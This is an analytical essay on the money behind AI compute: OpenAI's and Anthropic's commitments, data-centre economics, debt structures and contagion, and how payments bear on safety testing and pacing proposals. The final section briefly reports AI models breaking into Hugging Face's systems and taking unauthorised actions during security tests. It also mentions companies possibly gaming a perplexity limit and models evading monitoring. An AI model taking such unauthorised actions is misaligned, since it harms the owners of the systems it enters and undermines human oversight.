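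OpenAI's February target of $600 billion was less than half its earlier total of $1.4 trillion, but the two totals cover different periods. If the $1.4 trillion was for eight years, it averaged $175 billion a year. If the later totals cover 2026 to 2030, $600 billion averages $120 billion a year and $856 billion averages $171 billion. On those assumptions, OpenAI cut its planned yearly spending by about a third in February and had reversed nearly all of that cut by July.

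In the July presentation OpenAI also projected that it would spend $278 billion more than it took in through 2030. Revenue would therefore have to pay for at least 856 − 278 = $578 billion of compute, as well as staff and everything else. OpenAI's 2026 revenue should be about $35 billion if the fourth quarter matches the September rate. Revenue would then have to grow about 63% a year to total $578 billion over 2026–2030. *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026) reports that OpenAI projects roughly tenfold revenue growth, which would be about 78% a year if it runs from 2026 to 2030.

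Revenue was almost three times higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, so neither rate is out of reach. The cost forecast has been less accurate. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The earlier forecast for 2026 must have been about $25 billion, or 0.26 orders of magnitude below the new one, which is a large error for a forecast of spending within a year or so.

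### Thirteen years of revenue

Anthropic's filing of 2 November listed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. This ratio makes the commitments look harder to meet than they are, because the payments run until 2045.

An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. The first two amounts below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), with the first year subtracted from the total to 2030.

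| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031–2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

Half of the total falls after 2030. The next four years are the hard part, and the schedule allows an estimate of the growth they require. Suppose revenue starts at $17.0 billion a quarter and is multiplied by g every quarter, and Anthropic can spend a share s of it on these commitments. Revenue covers the 17 quarters to the end of 2030 if:

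s × 17.0 × (g + g² + … + g¹⁷) = 451.6

Compute and infrastructure took almost 60% of revenue in the third quarter, so 0.6 is a reasonable value for s. The last column gives the growth needed to cover the first year's $70.7 billion from that year's revenue alone.

| Share of revenue available | Growth per quarter to end of 2030 | Growth per quarter, first year alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% (68% a year) | 42% |
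| 60% | 10% (46% a year) | 23% |
| 80% | 7% (32% a year) | 11% |

If 60% of its revenue goes towards the commitments, Anthropic needs revenue to grow 46% a year, slightly less than it grew in the last quarter. But if revenue grew only 10% a quarter in the first year, that 60% would fall about $19 billion short of the year's payments. Anthropic could cover the shortfall from the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and credit it had in September.

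This calculation favours Anthropic in one respect, because it leaves out some future compute spending. A further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments lies outside the total commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If all of it fell due by 2030, the growth needed at a 60% share would rise to about 13% a quarter, or 64% a year. Anthropic may also have to sign more contracts to serve the customers who bring that growth.

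Growth could also keep slowing. The growth rate fell by about two-thirds in the last quarter. If it kept falling by two-thirds every quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year. Total revenue to the end of 2030 would then be about $355 billion, almost $100 billion less than the commitments, even before counting staff pay. Two growth rates are far too few to establish such a trend, but the example shows that whether revenue covers the commitments depends heavily on continued growth.

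Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while many of its own obligations are fixed. It owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. But it pays only as they deliver that capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If data centres open late, some payments will be delayed too.

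In December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. If the forecasts are well calibrated, revenue has roughly a one-in-ten chance of falling below the plan. The commitments were probably much smaller then, and outsiders can't see what growth rate Anthropic now puts at the 10th percentile.

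Meeting the payments takes less revenue than justifying the share price. If Anthropic's revenue grew 10% a quarter, it would be about $300 billion in 2030. When investors valued the company at $965 billion, Rolfes (2026) estimated in an analyst's note, *Anthropic*, that this valuation required revenue of $345–450 billion.

### Revenue that comes from other AI companies

Cloud companies cite large orders as evidence that demand will cover their spending. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* that Oracle's signed contracts for future services had reached $638 billion by the end of its 2026 financial year, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Its cloud infrastructure revenue was $5.8 billion in the latest quarter, up 93% in a year. If that growth continued, Oracle would work through the contracts in a little over four years. They equal more than 27 years of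 revenue at the latest quarter's level, but that figure is as misleading as Anthropic's 13 years because it ignores growth.

Whether Oracle gets the money depends heavily on OpenAI. Their agreement is worth about $300 billion, close to half of the total if Oracle counts all of it. OpenAI has also agreed to spend $138 billion with Amazon over eight years and $250 billion with Microsoft, which hasn't disclosed a timetable. Although these contracts are firm evidence of what OpenAI intends to buy, they are weak evidence of what its customers will pay, because OpenAI's current revenue covers less than half its costs.

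Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes a similar argument about the whole industry. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his calculation that companies that make chips and other equipment have an operating margin of 41%, while companies that sell models and applications have a margin of −59%. Slok concludes that investors, rather than customers, are paying for the chipmakers' profits.

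The gap has narrowed since. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined adjusted margin was −43% in the second quarter and −31% in the third. These figures exclude stock-based pay, so they aren't directly comparable with Slok's. The margin improved because revenue grew faster than the combined adjusted loss, which rose slightly from about $7.9 billion to $8.4 billion. Slok's argument now fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic, whose revenue covers nearly all of its costs.

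The largest cloud companies depend less on AI developers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the combined revenue of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud businesses at about $350 billion in the four quarters to late 2025. Most of it probably came from ordinary services such as web hosting, but none of the three publishes a full split between AI and other services. Adding this revenue to that of the AI developers would count some money twice, because Anthropic, for example, spends some of its revenue on Amazon's cloud services.

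### What a gigawatt must earn

A data centre covers its cost if its yearly income, after running costs, repays the capital with interest before the equipment loses its value. For capital K, interest rate r and a useful life of L years, the income needed each year is:

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))

A gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs roughly $40 billion. To repay that at 8% interest, the site must earn about $10 billion a year over five years, or $15.5 billion a year over three. Both figures are based on level income, but new chips keep making old ones less valuable. If rents fall as fast as chips' price-performance improves, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the site must earn much more at the start.

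| Useful life | Level income needed per year | First-year income if rents fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $15.5 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 5 years | $10.0 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 6 years | $8.7 billion | $17.4 billion |

People who disagree about how long chips last are often talking about different things, either how long a chip keeps working and finding users or how fast its rent falls. If rents stay level, extending a chip's life from three years to six cuts the income needed each year by 44%. If rents fall, it cuts the income needed in the first year by only 19%, because the extra years bring in so little. A chip that is still running after six years may therefore have been a bad investment.

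The table overstates the annual cost of the building, which outlasts several generations of chips. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networking make up $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt. If the assets bought with the other $12 billion last 20 years and rents stay constant, the income needed is $7.7 billion a year with five-year chips and $11.3 billion with three-year chips. The disputed two years of chip life therefore change the income needed by about $3.6 billion a year for each gigawatt.

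Carpinelli and her co-authors, economists at the Bank of Italy, warn that extreme heat may make chips fail early, but note that owners can move older chips to less demanding work. Running costs are low enough to allow this. They estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs costs $190,000 a year to run, against rent of $6.6 million or more, so rent could fall by over 90% and still cover the running costs. But a site short of power has another reason to replace old chips, because newer ones could earn more from the same electricity.

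Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years in a company's accounts. The number of years the company chooses changes its reported profit but not the cash it has spent, so it can't settle whether revenue will cover the commitments. Spreading the cost of $26 billion of servers over six years reduces reported profit by $4.3 billion a year, and over three years by $8.7 billion a year. If the company chooses six years and the chips lose their value in three, it will report profits that are too high at first and then have to recognise the loss. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that such a correction could be abrupt.

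### How soon a rack pays for itself

The same paper, published in January 2026, has the most optimistic estimate, which is that a rack earns back the investment in about a year. A rack costs about $3 million, or $4.5 million with its share of the land, building, power and cooling. In October 2025, Amazon, CoreWeave and Oracle listed on-demand prices of $756 to $1,152 an hour for a rack, or $6.6–10.1 million a year if it is never idle. After running costs, that would repay the investment in five to nine months. The paper's estimate is longer to allow for idle time, discounts and overheads that couldn't be measured.

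One objection is that on-demand prices reflect a shortage. They apply to capacity rented by the hour, while large customers sign long contracts at lower prices. The paper lists those discounts among the unknowns and accepts that scarcity supports current margins.

OpenAI's five-year agreement with Oracle suggests how large the discount can be. If the $300 billion buys between 4.5 GW and all 6 GW that OpenAI has contracted from Oracle, OpenAI pays $10–13 billion a year for each gigawatt. That is 25–44% of the $30–40 billion it costs to build a gigawatt, whereas a year at list prices comes to about 150–220% of a rack's full cost. At the contract price, payback takes roughly two to four years before running costs, so a five-year contract may well be profitable, but with a much smaller margin than the one-year estimate implies.

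Rental prices for training runs lead to a similar estimate. If each GPU in the rack does the work of 2.5 H100s, Denain and Wu's range of $1.50–3.00 an hour for an H100 is equivalent to $270–540 an hour for the rack, which then pays for itself in one to two years at full use. If rents then fall 1.49-fold a year, a new rack has to rent for about $270 an hour at first to break even over five years, or $310 an hour to break even over three. The bottom of Denain and Wu's range is therefore just enough to break even over five years, but too low to do so over three.

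Evidence of a compute shortage has become mixed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2026 that supply could meet only about 70% of demand, and in September OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute. More recently, The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Rates normally fall when better chips arrive, and the price-performance trend implies a fall of 33% a year. A much faster fall would mean that owners were also losing the premium they could charge while compute was scarce.

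### Figures that would decide the matter

Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2027 is the first figure to watch. That year's commitments would take less than 60% of revenue if it exceeded $118 billion, but more than 80% if it fell below $88 billion, in which case the company would probably have to draw on its cash or raise more. Its next schedule of commitments matters just as much, since revenue of $118 billion would be less reassuring if the payments due by 2030 had doubled.

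At 63% growth, OpenAI's revenue would be about $57 billion in 2027. The company expects to burn $40 billion that year. If it exceeds its projection by 80% again, it will burn $72 billion, bringing its two-year total to $117 billion, over 40% of the amount it projected it would burn through 2030.

Evidence on how long chips keep their value should come from contracts rather than list prices. By October 2027 the racks priced in 2025 will be two years old, and if the price-performance trend holds, their rent should have fallen from $756 to about $340 an hour. If customers are then signing multi-year contracts for them at well above $200 an hour, a five-year life will look realistic. If owners are accepting less than $100 an hour, the chips will have lost most of their value within about three years of going into service.

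## Who bears the loss if too much is built

When a data centre earns less than it cost, the contracts behind it determine who loses money. The US Federal Reserve first examined these contracts closely in November 2026, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Seven large technology companies had over $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and over $2 trillion of purchase commitments and guarantees. None of this appears as debt on their balance sheets.

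The $3 trillion is the face value of payments due over decades, and the companies will receive buildings, chips and electricity for most of the money, so it is not an estimate of losses. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Only $115 billion of that, about 4%, was guarantees for other companies. Leases came to $1.14 trillion, which would be worth about $790 billion today if the payments were spread evenly over 15 years and discounted at 5% a year.

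### Take-or-pay contracts and long leases

Under a take-or-pay contract, a buyer pays for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $276 billion under such contracts. If Anthropic's customers leave, its shareholders lose money first, and the cloud companies lose money only if Anthropic can't pay.

Buyers pay much more to avoid long commitments. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026), CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts at other companies bring in $9.7–18.7 million. A cloud company with short contracts earns more during a shortage, but it must find a new customer when each contract ends.

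Some large contracts also let the customer withdraw. According to Parekh, Anthropic can withdraw from a $45 billion deal with the cloud company Nscale if a major site in West Virginia runs late. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August, out of nearly 500,000 planned.

Oracle, by contrast, has obligations that last longer than its customer's. In December 2025 it disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its agreement with OpenAI lasts only five years. Oracle will then need OpenAI to renew, or other tenants to take the space, for at least ten more years. CoreWeave also signs leases of 15 years or more and rents out the capacity for shorter periods. Some investors therefore compare CoreWeave to WeWork, the office-rental company that went bankrupt in 2023, but CoreWeave rejects the comparison.

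### Meta's special-purpose vehicle

A special-purpose vehicle is a company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Blue Owl paid about $2.5 billion for 80% of the joint venture that owns Meta's Hyperion campus. The venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's value. Meta has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases starting in 2029, but it can leave all or part of the campus at each renewal.

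If Meta leaves, the joint venture sells the property and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. For example, if the minimum were $24 billion and the property sold for $15 billion, Meta would owe $9 billion. Lenders would lose money only if Meta couldn't pay, so most of the risk of overbuilding stays with Meta's shareholders even though the debt is outside its accounts.

Meta's balance sheet shows neither the future leases nor the guarantee, although Meta is certain to owe one or the other. Meta says payments under the guarantee are "not probable". The debt carries 6.58% interest, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, and the difference adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta accepts this cost to protect its credit rating and to keep investors valuing it as a software company.

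### Loans secured on chips

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a vehicle to borrow $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, and sells them if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has protected the senior lenders by promising to cover a shortfall, but junior lenders depend on the chips' resale price.

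The size of that shortfall depends on how quickly the borrower repays the loan and how quickly the chips lose value. Suppose the vehicle spends all $35 billion on chips and repays the debt evenly over five years, while chip prices follow Epoch AI's price-performance trend.

| Years after purchase | Debt left | Value of chips | Shortfall | Shortfall if forced sales halve the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
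| 1 | $28 billion | $23.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2 | $21 billion | $15.8 billion | $5.2 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 3 | $14 billion | $10.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $8.7 billion |
| 4 | $7 billion | $7.1 billion | None | $3.5 billion |

The last column matters because AI developers may well fail at the same time, and their lenders would then be selling similar chips. Broadcom's own business would probably be weak then too. Stefan Hepp, who wrote the Chicago Booth article, compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that guaranteed complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis.

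### Suppliers that finance their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion deal that commits it, until early 2032, to buy any data-centre capacity CoreWeave can't sell. The agreement makes lenders more willing to accept Nvidia's chips as security, which helps CoreWeave buy more of them.

The deal covers only a small part of CoreWeave's risk. Spread evenly, $6.3 billion is about $1 billion a year. In its second quarter of 2026 CoreWeave owed $640 million of interest, or about $2.6 billion a year, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (2026). It made an operating loss of $49 million before paying that interest. (That loss is after depreciation, so it doesn't mean that CoreWeave lacked the money to pay.)

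Nvidia has a newer and much larger guaranty, of up to $105 billion, for SB Energy's Ohio campus, where OpenAI is the tenant. Nvidia has to pay if specified tenants become insolvent or miss payments and fail to make them up. Its liability declines over 20 years. Nvidia earns more from such deals while demand is strong, but a collapse in AI spending could cut its chip sales and trigger the guaranty at the same time.

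### How one failure could spread

Suppose a cloud company leases a 1 GW building, fills it with $26 billion of chips and rents the capacity to an AI developer for $10 billion a year. It borrows $20 billion for the chips at 9% and repays the loan evenly over five years. The table shows the first year in billions of dollars. The lease and running costs are rough assumptions.

| | As planned | After a 30% price cut |
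|---|---|---|
| Payments from the developer | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Chip loan, with interest | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Lease on the building | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Running costs | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Left over | 1.9 | −1.1 |

The developer misses its revenue forecast and asks to pay the cloud company 30% less. By then, the developer's shareholders have lost money. The cloud company could insist on full payment, but it agrees to the cut because it would have to find another tenant in a weak market if the developer went bankrupt. Any cut above 19% leaves the cloud company short of cash, and its shareholders are the next to lose money.

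Lenders then charge the cloud company more. If its interest rate on new debt rises by five percentage points, as CoreWeave's bond yield did in autumn 2026, every $10 billion it borrows costs an extra $500 million a year. Investors who already own its bonds lose money as the bonds fall in price. If the company can't borrow, it may stop paying rent to the data centre's landlord. Landlords typically borrow 70–80% of the cost of the building and power equipment, so a 20–30% fall in value can wipe out their own investment. Any further fall reduces what the landlord's lenders can recover.

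The first company's trouble can spread to a second company whose customers are all paying on time. Suppose the second company has to refinance a $6 billion loan secured on chips worth $8 billion. The first company's lenders repossess and sell its chips, and the market price drops by a quarter. The second company's chips are now worth $6 billion, and a bank that lends 75% of their value will offer only $4.5 billion. The company must find the other $1.5 billion or default.

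*The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), the working paper behind Hepp's article, calls this kind of financing "reflexive". Long contracts raise company valuations, which let companies borrow more and build more. When investors doubt the contracts, valuations fall, and companies can borrow and build less.

Private-credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, would take many of the first losses. Hepp expects these losses to end up mainly with the pension plans and endowments that invest in the funds, and with insurers owned by private-equity firms. If a pension plan promises fixed benefits, the employer has to make up its losses, which for a public plan means that taxpayers do.

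### Electricity customers and taxpayers

Utilities build power lines and substations for large sites and recover the cost from customers over decades. If a data centre closes early or never opens, other customers may have to pay for equipment that nobody needs.

Some regulators now require data centres to bear more of this risk. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission ordered new data centres above 25 MW served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. These take-or-pay terms protect households. A site that signed up for 100 MW and used 40 MW would pay for 85 MW.

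The protection is incomplete because lines last longer than 12 years. Suppose a utility builds $500 million of lines for one site and spreads the cost evenly over 40 years. After 12 years, $350 million would remain, and other customers would have to pay it if the site closed and no new user took over the connection. Some regulators go further and refuse grid connections unless projects supply their own power, so that the developer and its lenders bear the loss if a power plant isn't needed.

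Taxpayers can lose in other ways. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and a state doesn't get that revenue back if the site closes. A federal guarantee would expose taxpayers to much larger losses.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, started a dispute over such a guarantee in November 2025 by suggesting that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon said that OpenAI wasn't seeking one and that she had confused her point by using the word. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman also rejected government guarantees for OpenAI's data centres.

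These denials don't settle what a government would do in a crisis. Feeley (2026) argues in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* that Washington will end up holding the risk. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the US would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Such dependence on construction gives politicians a reason to intervene, but they could support the wider economy without rescuing the companies' shareholders or lenders.

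### Credit conditions in autumn 2026

Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only about $23 billion in September. These widely repeated figures come from a Morgan Stanley report, according to 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车*. The fall was 80%, but June was the year's busiest month and September its second-quietest. September's issuance was 56% below the January-to-September average of about $52 billion a month.

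Morgan Stanley called the slowdown a pause. Companies had already borrowed heavily earlier in the year, permits and local politics were holding up projects, and some project loans needed new terms because interest rates had risen sharply. The bank expected borrowing to recover in the fourth quarter, and it probably has. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the $599 billion estimate as of late November. If that estimate uses roughly the same definition as Morgan Stanley's $466 billion for the first nine months, companies borrowed about $67 billion a month in October and November.

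Only weaker borrowers had troubles like CoreWeave's. In October, its shares and bonds slumped even though its chief executive pointed to a large backlog of orders, as Reuters reported in *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). One five-year bond had fallen 16% in price since July, and its yield had risen from 10% to 15%. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years, according to a press report quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026).

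The bond yield gives a similar figure. If s is the extra yield over government bonds, T the number of years and R the share of their money that lenders recover after a default, then:

P(default) ≈ 1 − e^(−sT / (1 − R))

The company's bonds yield about 10 percentage points more than government bonds, which yield about 5%. If bondholders would recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, that spread implies a 57% probability of default within five years. But investors also demand extra yield for bearing risk, on top of the losses they expect. If that accounts for half the spread, the probability falls to 34%, which is still very high for a company with 51 data centres.

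Oracle is a more important case because it is building much of Stargate. In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. In September, traders quoted a loan of about $18 billion for Oracle's New Mexico site at 89–91 cents on the dollar, according to *AI債務市場急凍* (Yam News, 2026). If the banks had sold the whole loan at those prices, they would have lost $1.6–2 billion. Construction delays, uncertainty over the site's power supply and Oracle's growing debt put buyers off.

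SB Energy has not completed a data centre and needs $174 billion to deliver contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI. It has put its share sale on hold. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reports that banks were also becoming more reluctant to lend to AI projects.

### Estimates of the damage

Hepp estimated that if investors sharply lowered their view of AI debt, credit losses would total $60–140 billion and AI-related shares would lose $10–14 trillion in value. These figures illustrate a severe case, and he gives no probability for it.

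The debts Hepp counts total about $1.07 trillion, so lenders would lose 6–13% of their money. Shareholders would lose at least 70 times as much as lenders. Most of the harm to ordinary savers would therefore probably come through the shares in their pensions and index funds. His credit estimate could be too low, because the debt total leaves out about $675 billion of leases that have not begun, and nobody can reliably measure lending by suppliers. He also had to estimate the size of private credit himself.

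Hepp doesn't expect a repeat of 2008, because the riskiest debts are mostly outside regulated banks and many of the lenders don't depend on short-term funding. He expects losses to appear slowly, through failed refinancings and lower valuations. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is "premature" to call the sector a systemic risk, but warns that complex financing spreads risk without reducing it and makes it harder to see who is exposed.

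Official bodies are more worried about links between companies. The Federal Reserve says the largest US bank groups have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in AI financing. That includes exposure to large technology firms and utilities, many of which could survive an AI bust. The Fed still considers the banking system sound, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). In a survey of 23 market contacts in September and October, 87% named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring.

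The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including ordinary debt. According to *CoreWeave Debt Hits $51B, Nasdaq Drops 2.1%* (Blake, 2026), the International Monetary Fund looked at 14 deals in which about $650 billion of debt relied on $1.4 trillion of promised revenue, or about $2.15 of revenue for each dollar borrowed. That revenue also has to cover interest and running costs, so the margin is smaller than the ratio suggests.

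### Why the damage may be limited

The largest companies can absorb heavy losses. Morgan Stanley puts the debt of the stronger hyperscalers at only 1.3 times their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or 0.4 times after subtracting cash. But Van Nieuwerburgh expects five hyperscalers to spend over $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They could cut that spending if demand weakened, which would protect them but hurt suppliers and developers that had counted on new orders.

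Another user can also take over unwanted capacity. Microsoft did so at Abilene, but it was short of capacity at the time. In a glut, the landlord would probably have to accept a lower rent.

Tighter credit could also prevent some of the excess from being built. Bernstein considers only about 35% of the planned US data-centre pipeline credible. An owner who can't get a loan before construction loses some land and planning costs, but a project that fails after the chips arrive can lose tens of billions of dollars. In autumn 2026, lenders became more cautious about CoreWeave and Oracle while the strongest companies could still borrow, which supports this argument. Tightening credit halfway through construction does more harm, because an unfinished building earns nothing.

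### Signs that stress is spreading

If a company couldn't refinance its debt even though its customers were paying on time, that would be stronger evidence of contagion than another fall in CoreWeave's shares. It would mean lenders had lost confidence in chips or data centres as collateral, not just in one borrower.

One more cut to Oracle's credit rating would take it below investment grade, and some funds would have to sell the company's bonds because their rules forbid them to hold riskier debt. Developers that borrow against Oracle's leases would probably have to pay more for their loans.

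Company accounts could also reveal trouble. If Meta, Broadcom or Nvidia recorded a large liability for a guarantee, it would mean the company now thought it would probably have to pay. Private-credit funds are likely to report losses later, because they revalue loans only periodically. But if several funds limited withdrawals at once, it would show that investors were trying to take their money out before the new valuations.

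## How compute commitments affect research, safety and the option to slow down

Large compute commitments can do harm even if the companies repay every lender. A company that owes billions for computing power may cut its safety tests short, neglect unusual research or refuse to slow down when its models become dangerous. Governments that depend on the spending may be reluctant to interfere. There is much less evidence for these risks than there is on debt and revenue.

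### Pressure to release models sooner

In its share-sale filing, which Kahn quotes, Anthropic says it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments. Large fixed payments give a company a reason to test less, because extra testing delays income from a new model and gives customers time to switch while the payments continue.

Critics usually make a broader argument about commercial pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the race "to win market share and attract investor cash". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but neither author singles out compute payments.

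The documented cases also point to competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, under pressure to keep its lead. Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training past a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. According to Semafor, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a reason that a company with no fixed payments could also have given.

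OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed down despite the cost. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at the time (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, that its product teams stopped developing new features, and that both companies have slowed the release of some models.

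These pauses were short and came when both companies could raise money easily. They show that a company with large commitments can still be cautious, but not what it would do if it were running out of cash.

Comparing Google with OpenAI and Anthropic could help show whether compute payments shorten testing before release, because Google faces the same competitors but can pay for compute from its other businesses. Each developer would need to publish the dates when a model finished training, entered outside testing and went on sale. If testing periods shrank more at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google as payments rose, the payments would be a likely cause. If they shrank equally at all three, competition would be the better explanation.

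### Whether hardware narrows research

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware available, which she called the "hardware lottery". A company that has paid for a million chips to train large models has an extra reason to favour ideas that use them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. He said the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. He noted that no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs. Sutskever's company has far less compute than its largest rivals, so this view serves his interests, but the history supports his point about the transformer.

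The usual reply is that GPUs are general-purpose chips that can run many methods. The shift to reasoning models in 2024 is good evidence for this, because developers moved much of their effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning without waiting for a new kind of chip. Final training runs also take only a small part of spending on research compute, which leaves plenty for experiments.

More specialised chips could restrict a company more. Anthropic has agreements for up to 5 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips and about 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Both are built for the arithmetic today's models need, so they might work poorly for a very different method.

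A company's beliefs about AI may narrow its research more than its hardware does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that most AI methods are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. A company that believes this will concentrate on scaling, regardless of which contracts it has signed.

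Researchers could separate the two causes by finding a method that works well in small experiments but runs slowly on existing chips. If companies with few chips adopted it long before those with large commitments, hardware would be the more likely cause. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

### The proposals of November and December 2026

On 22 November, Pachocki also proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity (e raised to the power of a model's loss, so lower is better). Developers would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

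On 30 November OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

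Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to relying on perplexity (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). First, perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137). Second, companies could change their training to make the measured loss look worse without making the model less capable. Third, a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents.

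Compute commitments strengthen the last objection. A company that reaches the limit still has to pay for its chips, so using them for more reinforcement learning costs almost nothing extra. It could also use the time to find better training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes this second problem from Anthropic's reply. Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, if his results for open models also apply to closed ones.

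Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support a perplexity limit but think other measures would work better (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

One alternative is to regulate how companies use their compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development, so customers accounted for about 20% of the total. A 70% minimum would require Anthropic to raise that share about 3.5-fold, and it would probably have to cut prices to attract enough customers.

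### What a six-month halt would cost

A complete halt in training is the simplest case for working out how much commitments raise the cost of slowing down, though neither company has proposed one. Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

If Anthropic stopped all training for six months but kept selling access to its existing models, it would owe about $35 billion under its commitments for that period, the same as if it had kept training. The halt would therefore cost Anthropic the revenue it lost by not having newer models, minus whatever it saved or earned with the idle chips.

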